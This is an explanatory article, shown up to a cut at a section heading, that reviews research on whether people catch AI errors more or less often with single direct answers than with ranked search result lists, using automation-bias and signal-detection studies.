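# Single answers, ranked lists and people's ability to catch AI errors

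## What counts as catching an AI's error?

A computer system can respond to a question in two broad ways. It can show a ranked list of results or options, ordered by estimated relevance or likelihood, and let the user choose. Or it can give a single answer, meaning one reply presented as the answer, in a box on a web page, in a chat window or aloud. Web search engines began with lists, but their makers have since moved toward single answers. The newer single answers mostly come from large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and write replies to questions.

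Some AI answers are wrong, and often only the person who asked is in a position to notice. Errors may be harder to notice in a single answer than they were in a page of competing results. Testing this requires a careful definition of what counts as noticing an error.

### From lists to direct answers

Before the 1980s, people with a hard question often went to a librarian, who interviewed them briefly and pointed them to sources, as the information scientist Chirag Shah and the linguist Emily Bender recount in *Situating Search* (2022). Web search replaced the interview with a keyword box and a page of links, traditionally ten. The searcher still had to open the pages and put an answer together.

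Search companies then started placing content on the results page itself. Google's featured snippet is a passage copied from one web page and boxed above the other results. *Direct Answers in Google Search Results* still described it as new in 2020. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa gave single answers to people who had no screen in front of them. OpenAI introduced the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that appear above the search results with links to cited pages. AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users by the middle of 2025, according to Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search*. Google also offers AI Mode, a conversational version of Search.

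### One question in six formats

Shah and Bender give an example that works for every format. Someone in the United States wants to phone a nurse for advice at night and types, "What is the number of a 24-hour advice nurse?" They don't realize that the right number depends on their hospital or insurance plan. On many web pages, organizations invite "you" to call at any hour, but mean their own patients.

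On an ordinary results page, the caller sees several alternative links and can tell from the web addresses and titles which hospital or insurer is the source of each. The pages also give different numbers, but the caller has to notice the disagreement. Shah and Bender claim only that the caller has a chance of making the connection.

A featured snippet shows one of those pages in a box above the other results. The caller sees a passage, a number and the page they came from, but nothing in the box indicates that the next page down gives a different number.

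An AI Overview may blend several pages into a short text with links. Google changed how it shows these sources more than once in 2026. Hovering over an inline link on a desktop computer now shows the website's name or the page's title, 9to5Google reported. *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in October Google added more inline links, aimed to place them higher and attached some context on why they matter. Google also began testing a section for official websites at the top of AI Mode responses. For the advice-nurse question, that section could be the most useful part of the screen, because an official site carries the insurer's name. But some summaries on desktop now open fully expanded, with a box for follow-up questions, so the websites start further down the page, as *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026)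 noted in August. Readers still learn that the pages disagree only if the summary mentions it or they open two of them.

A chat reply has no list of other results below it. Shah and Bender expected a chatbot to give one number, possibly a made-up one, with a link to a page that might not contain it. They thought that matching a human specialist here would take "science-fiction level advances in technology". That view is now outdated, since a current chatbot can ask which insurer the caller has. When it does not ask, the caller gets one number and must open a link or ask another question to discover that there are others.

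A spoken answer gives people the least information for catching an error. The caller hears a number, perhaps after the name of the website it came from, but sees no alternatives and can't look back at the answer.

The last format is a shortlist, which gives a few candidate answers rather than a few documents. Here it might be four phone numbers, each with an insurer's name beside it. A shortlist shows the alternatives and how they disagree, but it may or may not show the sources. (Some shortlists, called prediction sets, are longer when the model is less certain.) A shortlist would work well for this caller, but mostly because of the labels, since without them the caller would have to guess which number to use.

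### What a direct answer costs and what it saves

The best-known statement of the worry is *The dilemma of the direct answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2020). It traces how search engines went from listing sources that match a query, to recommending a single source, to extracting an answer from it. Users seem to prefer the extracted answer, but the paper argues that its drawbacks for both users and developers are greater than they first appear.

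Two of the three were blunter when they spoke to MIT Technology Review. Hagen said that the answer to most questions is "It depends", and that this is hard to get across to someone who is searching. Stein added that better technology would not remove the problem, because the world is complex enough that nobody quite knows what a good answer is, and people stop thinking about that once they see a direct answer. Stein would like search engines to give reasons and set out the pros and cons of different viewpoints. The dilemma is that this would take away the convenience of a direct answer, and people who never open the second page of results will not want to read competing arguments either.

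Shah and Bender identify three problems with giving an answer where a search engine used to give a list of pages. First, a single answer suggests that the matter is closed. In 2021 Google responded to the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with a snippet naming Kannada, which some 40 million people speak. A list of pages would not have endorsed the premise in the same way. Second, a blended answer masks the range of sources. If someone facing eviction searches for help, the matching pages will come from state and local governments, charities and predatory companies. A list lets that person see the mix, whereas a synthesized paragraph with one link does not. Third, the generated text may be false, which leaves the searcher in a dead end that is hard to back out of.

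Both papers argue these points without relying on observations of users missing errors. Shah and Bender also concede that purveyors of misinformation optimize their pages to rank beside credible ones, and that an ordinary results page does little to help users tell them apart. So hiding disagreement between sources harms only users who would have looked at it and could have judged it. The open question is how many users this describes.

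There is a strong case for direct answers, mostly because they save time and effort. Bender keeps a voice assistant in her kitchen to convert units in recipes, where each question has one right answer and her hands may be covered in flour. Google's Pandu Nayak promoted an early language-model search system by saying it would spare people a string of separate queries when they prepare for something like a hike up Mount Fuji. People's behavior fits this too. Someone who has read the weather on a results page has no reason to click on it. In a study of query logs, *Addressing People's Information Needs* found that content placed directly on the results page can reduce people's other interaction with that page, and it treated repeat use as a better sign of value than clicks.

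Popularity is poor evidence about errors, however. A caller with the wrong nurse's number is a satisfied user until somebody picks up the phone.

### Four outcomes, and two measures that blur them

An answer can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it, which makes four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answer** | Overreliance: a missed error | A caught error |
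| **Right answer** | Well-placed acceptance | Underreliance: a false alarm |

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI answers that users reject or correct. The false alarm rate is the share of right AI answers that users reject. Each rate describes only one row of the table, so researchers need to measure both.

It can be hard to decide what belongs in the top row. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that LLM outputs can be partly correct or concern matters of opinion. Some cases are clear, such as the lawyers they mention who filed a court brief with six nonexistent citations from an LLM. The nurse's number is harder to classify because it is genuine and works but is wrong for this caller. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by choosing questions with known answers, which makes the results clearer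 but somewhat less realistic.

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than measuring how much they rely on it, but trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the relationship between the two is not linear. People also rely on a machine to save time or reduce their workload, so someone with a low opinion of a chatbot may still copy its answer when in a hurry. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) also notes that higher reported trust does not necessarily go with better reliance. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough either because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes, agreement may only mean that the person and the system had the same idea.

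Average accuracy misleads in a different way, and more so as the AI improves. In an invented example, an AI gets 90 out of 100 answers right. A user who accepts every answer finishes with 90 right and has caught no errors. A second user corrects five of the ten errors but also replaces nine right answers with wrong ones, finishing with 86 right. The first user has the higher average accuracy, although only the second caught any errors.

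### Discrimination and response bias

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart and how readily they report a problem.

Suppose every answer leaves the user with some amount of doubt. Wrong answers leave more doubt on average than right ones, but the amounts scatter, forming two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The user rejects any answer whose doubt exceeds a personal threshold. Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations, the definition that *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives. At zero the user cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. Response bias, written c, is how far the threshold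 sits from the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −(z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Placing the center of the right-answer curve at 0, the center of the wrong-answer curve at d' and the threshold at t shows why the formulas work. The share of wrong answers beyond the threshold then has a z of d' − t, and the share of right answers beyond it has a z of −t. The first z minus the second is d'. Their average with the sign flipped is c, which equals t − d'/2, the distance from the midpoint between the two centers to the threshold. A user with a positive c leans toward accepting answers, and one with a negative c toward rejecting them.

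In an invented example, users of a chatbot catch 40% of its wrong answers and reject 10% of its right ones. The company adds a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, and both rates go up.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| After the warning | 60% | 25% | 0.93 | 0.21 |

Users catch 50% more errors with the warning, but only because it makes them more suspicious of everything. Their ability to tell errors from correct answers, measured by d', does not improve and if anything declines slightly.

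That may still be worthwhile, depending on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each mistake is. If this chatbot gets 50 answers in 1,000 wrong, the warning leads people to catch ten more errors and reject about 140 more right answers. Many people would accept that for a drug dose, where rejecting an answer means phoning the pharmacist, but nobody would for restaurant opening hours. Suspicion becomes less worthwhile as AI improves, because right answers increasingly outnumber wrong ones. Better discrimination doesn't have this drawback, but it is harder to produce.

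Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without further help, and one group could explore the evidence without any recommendation. Neither accuracy nor discrimination (d') differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations had a lower threshold, meaning they needed less evidence to declare a theme present, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people working alone. Knowing more about the task improved discrimination but did not prevent the shift in threshold. Recommendations did save time, as people who received them took an average of 28.9 seconds per decision and the explorers took 48.5. A "hit"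 in this experiment is a theme found, so the experiment measures how advice changes people's standards of evidence and does not directly give the rate at which they caught the AI's errors.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, come closer to that. They pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgment clashed with the AI's and the AI was wrong, they stuck to their own view 80% of the time. As a catch rate that sounds excellent. But when the AI was right, they adopted its advice in only 34% of the clashes, a false alarm rate of 66%. Put through the formulas, the two pooled rates give a d' of roughly 0.4. People were mostly just stubborn, and stubbornness happens to look like vigilance whenever the machine is wrong. (Berger and colleagues score acceptance of right advice as the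 hit, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d' unchanged.)

Those figures leave out the cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, but it disagreed with a person who was right in only 13% of all cases. If people who already agreed with the AI did not change their minds, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, the catch rate drops from 80% to about 45% when all wrong answers are counted. Someone looking up a nurse's number usually has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's, so any doubt has to come from what is on the screen.

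## Do people miss more errors with one answer than with a results list?

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They asked 90 people in the United States to imagine running an urban delivery service and to choose between two SUVs, five times. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two search tools. One used Bing and returned a list of links with descriptions. The other ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and gave a single answer with no links.

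The fifth comparison was the same for everyone and was chosen to elicit an error. The task asked for cargo space with the rear seats down, but the model tended to give the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's space with the seats up. This made the 4Runner look smaller than the other vehicle, when it was actually roomier.

| | List of links | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
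| Right choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choices, fifth task | 93% | 47% |

The small difference on the first four tasks was not statistically significant. On the fifth, the single-answer group did far worse.

Of the 51 people with the single-answer tool, 24 (47%) chose the right vehicle because the tool had given them correct figures. The other 27 received a wrong answer, and all of them chose the wrong vehicle without noticing the error, so the 47% doesn't measure how many people caught errors. The two groups differed mostly in how they searched. None of the 27 asked again about the same car, and 23 of them asked only one question, most of them by pasting in the wording of the task. People who asked once and got a right answer had tended to rephrase the task, and the 11 who ran four or more searches all received accurate figures.

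None of the 27 people caught the error. There was only one error to catch, and with so few people, the true catch rate for it could still be as high as about 10%. The users also didn't sense that anything was wrong. At the end, both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, and the single-answer group rated the experience 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the list group.

The 93% doesn't measure how often people caught the error either, since those with the list did well largely because they never saw the wrong figure. Many landed on product or comparison pages that gave both measurements for both cars. The experiment therefore shows that people believed a wrong single answer, but not that they would have spotted the same error in a list.

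The two tools also differed in more than the number of answers they gave. The list named its sources, linked to them and drew on different information. Spatharioti and colleagues picked the fifth question because the model failed on it. If they had picked one on which the top search results were wrong, people using the list might have done badly. The stakes were also low, since participants earned $4 for finishing, and the researchers can't rule out that some thought their job was to repeat what the tool told them. In a second experiment, coloring the doubtful figures made people more likely to search again. Finally, the model dates from the spring of 2023 and, unlike current chatbots, could not search the web or hold a conversation.

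### A newer model, with the evidence on the same screen

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) used a much more capable model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and made checking easy. Their 917 participants answered questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. In each of three rounds, they saw three questions and three YouTube videos of at most five minutes each, and the answer to each question was in one of the videos. One group had only the videos, while a second also had an AI assistant that had processed them. A third group had the same assistant, but in the last round it switched without notice to giving plausible false answers.

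People's accuracy then depended on whether they had watched the part of the video that held the answer. Those who had watched it were right only 5 to 9 percentage points less often than people without any AI. Those who had skipped it were right about 20% of the time, roughly 30 points below people without AI who had also skipped it. That 20% overstates how many errors they caught, because the assistant, which was meant to deceive them, sometimes gave the right answer. People had skipped the relevant part for 45% of answers in that round with short videos and 60% with long ones.

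People's confidence averaged around 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no AI, a helpful one or a deceptive one. A few people did become suspicious. With short videos, 7.9% of people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part when the assistant was helpful, compared with 15.7% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%. Most people never checked the evidence, although it was one click away and lasted a few minutes at most.

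The alternative to the assistant was a set of videos, not a list of links, so the experiment is better evidence about single answers than about lists. Participants also chose whether to watch, and the careful ones presumably watched more, which would exaggerate the benefit of watching. Møller and colleagues stress that the assistant had earned trust over two helpful rounds before it began to deceive participants. That limits what they can conclude about deceptive assistants in general, but it makes the experiment more relevant to capable AI, whose errors usually come after a long run of right answers.

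The helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points among people who skipped the relevant part of the video. Both this gain and the loss came from people's habit of taking the assistant's word.

### The same words in different formats

In both of these experiments, people with different tools saw different information. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 1,222 people, that kept the words constant and changed only how they were presented. Participants read or heard short texts on subjects such as appendicitis and the sinking of the Titanic. The texts were presented as an encyclopedia entry, as a chatbot's reply that appeared gradually, or as speech from a voice assistant. Half of the texts contained errors, some of which a reader could spot without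 knowing the subject. For example, one text advised making loud noises when you meet a wolf so that it will not notice you.

Anderl and colleagues asked participants to rate how credible each text was, then measured how much lower the inaccurate texts scored. In both experiments the difference was smaller for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia, so listeners were worse at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones. The evidence on chatbots is weaker, because the difference was significantly smaller for chat than for the encyclopedia in the second experiment (p = 0.029) but not in the first (p = 0.212). Brand names made no difference, as an unnamed chatbot had much the same effect as ChatGPT.

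The participants said they generally trusted online encyclopedias most. They still found particular statements more credible when they came from a chatbot or voice assistant, which is another reason not to rely on questionnaires about trust. But the participants only watched recordings of someone else's search. The researchers also excluded 44 people from the first experiment for looking things up, which is one of the main ways people catch errors outside a laboratory.

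Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a clearer difference. They showed 405 people in Poland four health texts, two true and two false, in one of three formats. Participants rated the texts' credibility from 1 to 5.

| | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
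| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Compared with the article, the ChatGPT conversation roughly halved the difference in credibility between true and false texts. The two formats' average credibility over all four texts did not differ significantly, so the average alone would not reveal this effect.

Forum posts did even worse than ChatGPT, so the effect is not unique to AI. It may come from the conversational format, or from incidental details such as the article's photograph or the forum post's username, which suggested health expertise. There were also only two false texts, one of which recommended drinking urine, so the results may not apply to other errors.

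Participants in both studies read or heard one text at a time and never saw a results list. The studies therefore test the effect of a chatbot's conversational style, but not the effect of removing competing answers.

### The same evidence, raw or digested

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, came closest to isolating that loss. They asked 80 people to judge whether 20 claims each were true or false. Half the claims were true, and all came from a collection written to fool readers. One group saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. Another saw a short verdict and explanation that ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) had written from the same ten paragraphs.

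On average, people were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and both groups did better than people who saw only the claim (59%). The explanation looks like the better tool on these averages, because people took about a minute per claim with it and two and a half minutes with the passages.

Si and colleagues then separated the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly, 78% of the total, from those it had judged incorrectly. Each claim was either true or false, so anyone who was right where ChatGPT was wrong had in effect rejected its verdict. Participants' accuracy on the two groups of claims therefore converts directly into catch rates and false alarm rates. These rates give d' (how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) and c (how strongly they lean toward accepting).

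| Shown with the claim | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Ten passages | 54% | 21% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 35% | 13% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Explanation and passages | 43% | 13% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 56% | 27% | 0.76 | 0.23 |

"Catch" and "false alarm" are slightly imprecise terms for three of these groups, because people who saw nothing, only the passages, or arguments for both sides did not know ChatGPT's verdict. Their figures only measure how well they judged the claims ChatGPT got wrong and the claims it got right.

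When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation judged claims less accurately than people who had no help. But people who read the passages judged only 54% of these claims correctly, barely better than chance. The claims were hard, and for nearly a fifth of them the ten passages did not contain all the evidence.

The last two columns suggest that the explanation's single verdict made people readier to accept an answer without making them much worse at judging it. In every group that had something to read, d' was between about 0.7 and 1, whereas c varied from 0.23 to 0.76. The evidence is tentative because each group had just 16 people. The 19-point difference in catch rate between explanation and passages is only a little over twice its standard error, and the differences in d' are too small to interpret.

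In explaining their decisions, participants who believed a wrong explanation often said that it sounded convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so went along with it. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. People who saw only the explanation most often caught errors by noticing that ChatGPT had contradicted itself (41% of catches). For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American statesman Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and is buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. Better models contradict themselves less often, so their readers have fewer of these clues.

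People who read only explanations were less sure of their judgments than people who read passages, whether or not those judgments were right, but they still relied on the explanations. This result runs against the usual worry about overconfident users.

Si and colleagues compared reading the evidence with reading someone else's conclusion from it. This is an important part of the change from lists to single answers, but not all of it. Unlike a page of search results, the ten Wikipedia paragraphs all came from one trusted website and rarely competed with one another, and no one had to choose which to open.

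### Equal averages, unequal catch rates

Several larger or broader experiments are more favorable to single answers. Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *A New Era of Online Search?*, assigned a representative sample of 1,526 Americans to ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users were faster and more likely to find the correct solution, although people still said they preferred Google.

The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Participants had to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks by set criteria. On the theme parks, where the facts were harder to find, 59% of ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the results list gave many people almost no help. Only 12% of ChatGPT users visited another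 website, compared with 73% of Google users, but on average skipping that step did not hurt their choices.

*How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared Bing's ordinary results with Bing Chat's written answers, which included citations. People found Bing Chat less effort and a better experience, and no less credible. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that performance did not differ between the two, though people felt more successful with the chatbot. On political questions, Taylor and Richey (2024) and Luettgau and colleagues (2025), both cited by Møller and colleagues, found that people learned about as much from a chatbot as from searching with Google.

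These results are good evidence that single answers are useful. They are weak evidence about catching errors, and Yazan and colleagues, who studied people with both a chatbot and web search, make the same objection to relying on averages. An early comparison by Xu, Feng and Chen (2023), in *ChatGPT vs. Google*, shows why. Overall, ChatGPT users scored 8.55 out of 10 and Google users 8.77, a difference within the margin of error, as the usability website UX Tigers reported. But the ChatGPT group did worse on the fact-checking tasks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. (Google users were no more inclined to question their sources. They just had to visit more web pages to find anything.)

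The arithmetic is simple when each question has two possible answers. If p is the share of AI answers that are right, then

accuracy = p × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − p) × catch rate

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT was right on 78% of claims (p = 0.78). That gives an average accuracy of 76% for people who read its explanation and 74% for people who read the passages, close to the averages the researchers measured. Compared with people who read the passages, those who read the explanation scored 19 points lower on the claims ChatGPT got wrong and 8 points higher on the rest. The loss and the gain nearly cancel, so the overall averages are only 2 points apart.

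The result depends heavily on p. With these rates, passages give the better average when the AI is right less than about 70% of the time, and explanations do when it is right more often than that. Suppose the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved exactly as before. Out of 1,000 claims, the two groups would make these mistakes:

| | Wrong where the AI is wrong | Wrong where the AI is right | Total wrong |
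|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | about 33 | about 124 | about 156 |
| Passages | 23 | about 200 | about 223 |

People with the explanation would make far fewer mistakes overall but still miss more of the AI's errors. Real behavior would probably change as the AI improved. Its remaining errors might be subtler, which would lower the catch rate, and users might stop second-guessing it, which would also lower the false alarm rate. Because the AI would be right far more often than wrong, average accuracy could rise even if people caught a smaller share of its errors.

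For someone who only wants to be right as often as possible, the single answer is then the better choice, and it takes less than half the time. The passages are better only if the ten or so extra AI errors that people miss with the explanation are worse than the 76 or so mistakes it prevents.

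## Why would a single answer make errors harder to notice?

Researchers have suggested several causes. A single answer comes with no alternative to compare it with and fewer clues about its source. It can arrive before the user has thought about the question, it usually reads smoothly, and the user may feel that someone else is responsible for it. Much of the best evidence comes from flight simulators, because aviation researchers were studying computers that recommend actions decades before people had chatbots.

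### No rival answer to contradict it

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The study was about automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. This bias can cause omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. It can also cause commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it or despite other information that contradicts it. Dialing a wrong number given by a chatbot is a commission error, while missing a dangerous drug interaction because the chatbot left it out is an omission error.

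*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers had warned these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

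| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the students' overall scores, but they followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, even though a gauge or the map contradicted every one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) attributed this to the computer's "face credibility". Yet the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

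This may not count against the idea that a rival answer protects people, because the students may never have looked at the one on their screen. Skitka tested this by asking 70 other students to imagine flying a plane with two engines. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students read both reports, along with how reliable each source was, and decided which engine to shut down. Across 18 versions of the choice, they showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than seeing and discounting them.

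The engine choices were hypothetical, and participants had no joystick task competing for their attention. Still, the choices suggest that a rival answer helps when the user takes it in. Users would probably notice the disagreement if a results page showed four different phone numbers in its descriptions. If they had to open two of the pages to find it, they may overlook it, as they could the gauges in the corner of the simulator.

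### Missing clues about who says so

The engine choices also show that people use information about a source when they have it. But web addresses don't come with a reliability percentage, and the clues people do get can mislead them, as the forum username may have done in Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's experiment.

It is hard to say how much missing clues matter on their own, because comparisons of search tools tend to remove the sources and the competing answers together, as Spatharioti and colleagues did with their two car-shopping tools. The insurer's name would settle the question about the nurse's number, but most people would have little idea which of two unfamiliar websites to believe about the sinking of the Titanic.

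### An answer that comes before the user's own thinking

People who see a proposal before they have formed a view tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring may explain why an AI's recommendation lowered the amount of evidence Benk and Miller's participants needed. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) followed the process more closely by having 30 airline pilots think aloud as they planned routes around storms. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the planning software. The simplest let pilots sketch routes on a map and calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another would also find a route if the pilot asked for one. The most automated version displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem.

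In one of the four cases, the automatic suggestion was bad. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested a route between two severe thunderstorm cells that might have grown together. Of the ten pilots who were shown this route automatically, four chose it, as did three of those who could ask for a route and one of those who could only sketch. With such small groups, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

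The result was clearer in another case, where the software's route was acceptable but ran close to a storm. In each group that could get a computer route, nine of the ten pilots chose that route, compared with two of the ten who sketched. Six of the sketchers flew farther north in case the forecast was wrong. They had to choose their route one leg at a time, so they zoomed in where the storm was nearest. Most of the other pilots looked at the whole map, where the computer's route seemed fine.

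The pilots who accepted the bad route had put some thought into the choice. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions worked out routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups. Several found a better route to the west but rejected it because it had moderate turbulence in the last third. They went back to the computer's route by default, without considering how the storms around it might develop. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

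Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Alberdi (2009) also objects to the word because it encourages people to prescribe more training, which doesn't address every cause. The pilots did consider alternatives, but they examined them more harshly than the answer they had seen first. A user who opens a second website after reading a chatbot's reply could easily do the same.

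Pilots who had to do the work themselves sometimes chose worse routes. In a case with headwinds to the south, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose a southern route that took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel, while none of the pilots with automatic suggestions did.

### Fluent wording

People often treat careful writing as a sign of careful work, so a well-written answer may seem more reliable than it is. Some participants in Si and colleagues' study found ChatGPT's wrong explanations convincing, but the quotations from Wikipedia, rather than the style, may have persuaded them.

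Fluent wording may make an error more believable, but the flight simulator study suggests that people will accept wrong answers without it. The aid in that study gave only brief prompts, and students still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### A sense that the machine is responsible

After the simulated flights, Skitka asked the students whether the aid had allowed them to offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly had made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). But because the questions came afterward, students who had followed the aid for an hour may have been describing what they did.

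Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tried to change professional pilots' sense of responsibility by making them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but perhaps conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more carefully. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues they had expected but that were not there, so asking people whether they checked an answer may not reveal much.

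In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Neither having a second person to help monitor the instruments nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a difference. Students with the usual training, who learned that they could check the aid, averaged 3.84 commission errors out of a possible six. Students told that they must check it averaged 3.31, not a significant improvement. Those who also learned about omission and commission errors averaged 2.59 commission errors, but made no fewer omission errors. Feeling responsible may well make people more careful, but it seems hard to produce that feeling by instruction.

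### When is it worth checking?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it, and accept the AI's answer when checking does not seem worthwhile. This account covers several of the causes above. In this account, overreliance is not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

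A simple version of the account says that people check when

p × s × L > C

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, s is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and C is the cost of checking. In an invented example, calling the wrong nurse line wastes time worth $10. Opening other websites takes three minutes, worth 60 cents, and would reveal 80% of errors.

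| Situation | p | L | Expected gain from checking | C | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly unreliable chatbot | 10% | $10 | $0.80 | $0.60 | Yes |
| A better chatbot | 2% | $10 | $0.16 | $0.60 | No |
| The better chatbot, asked about a drug dose | 2% | $1,000 | $16.00 | $0.60 | Yes |
| The better chatbot, with other answers already on the screen | 2% | $10 | $0.16 | $0.02 | Yes |

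The user of the better chatbot is right not to check its answers about nurse lines, and so misses every error in them. Other answers on the screen change this because a first check then takes only a glance. They can also raise p, the user's estimate of the chance of an error. If the user sees a second number that differs from the first and raises p to 40%, a full three-minute check has an expected gain of $3.20 and is well worth doing. With a single answer, nothing on the screen prompts the user to revise the 2% estimate.

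Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also drew its proposed path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Drawing the path had no detectable effect on overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone.

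The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI gave the same path as a string of directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on its wrong answers as much as they did with no explanation. In a version where the line turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

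The experiments make a good case that effort and rewards affect checking. But anyone who follows a line through a maze can see where it crosses a wall, whereas a chatbot's explanation can be coherent even if its premises are false. This may be why the maze line helped people to catch errors while ChatGPT's explanations of Wikipedia passages did not.

The account is also too easy to fit to the facts afterwards. Looking at a gauge on the same screen would seem to take almost no effort, so the simulator results seem to count against it. But the joystick demanded constant attention and the students were only earning course credit, so perhaps even a glance took a lot of effort and they had little to gain from being right. Such explanations are hard to refute unless somebody measures the effort beforehand, as Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to do in their last experiment. The account also mostly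 concerns whether people check, and some of Layton's pilots ended up with the bad route even though they all checked.

### All the options, a few or one

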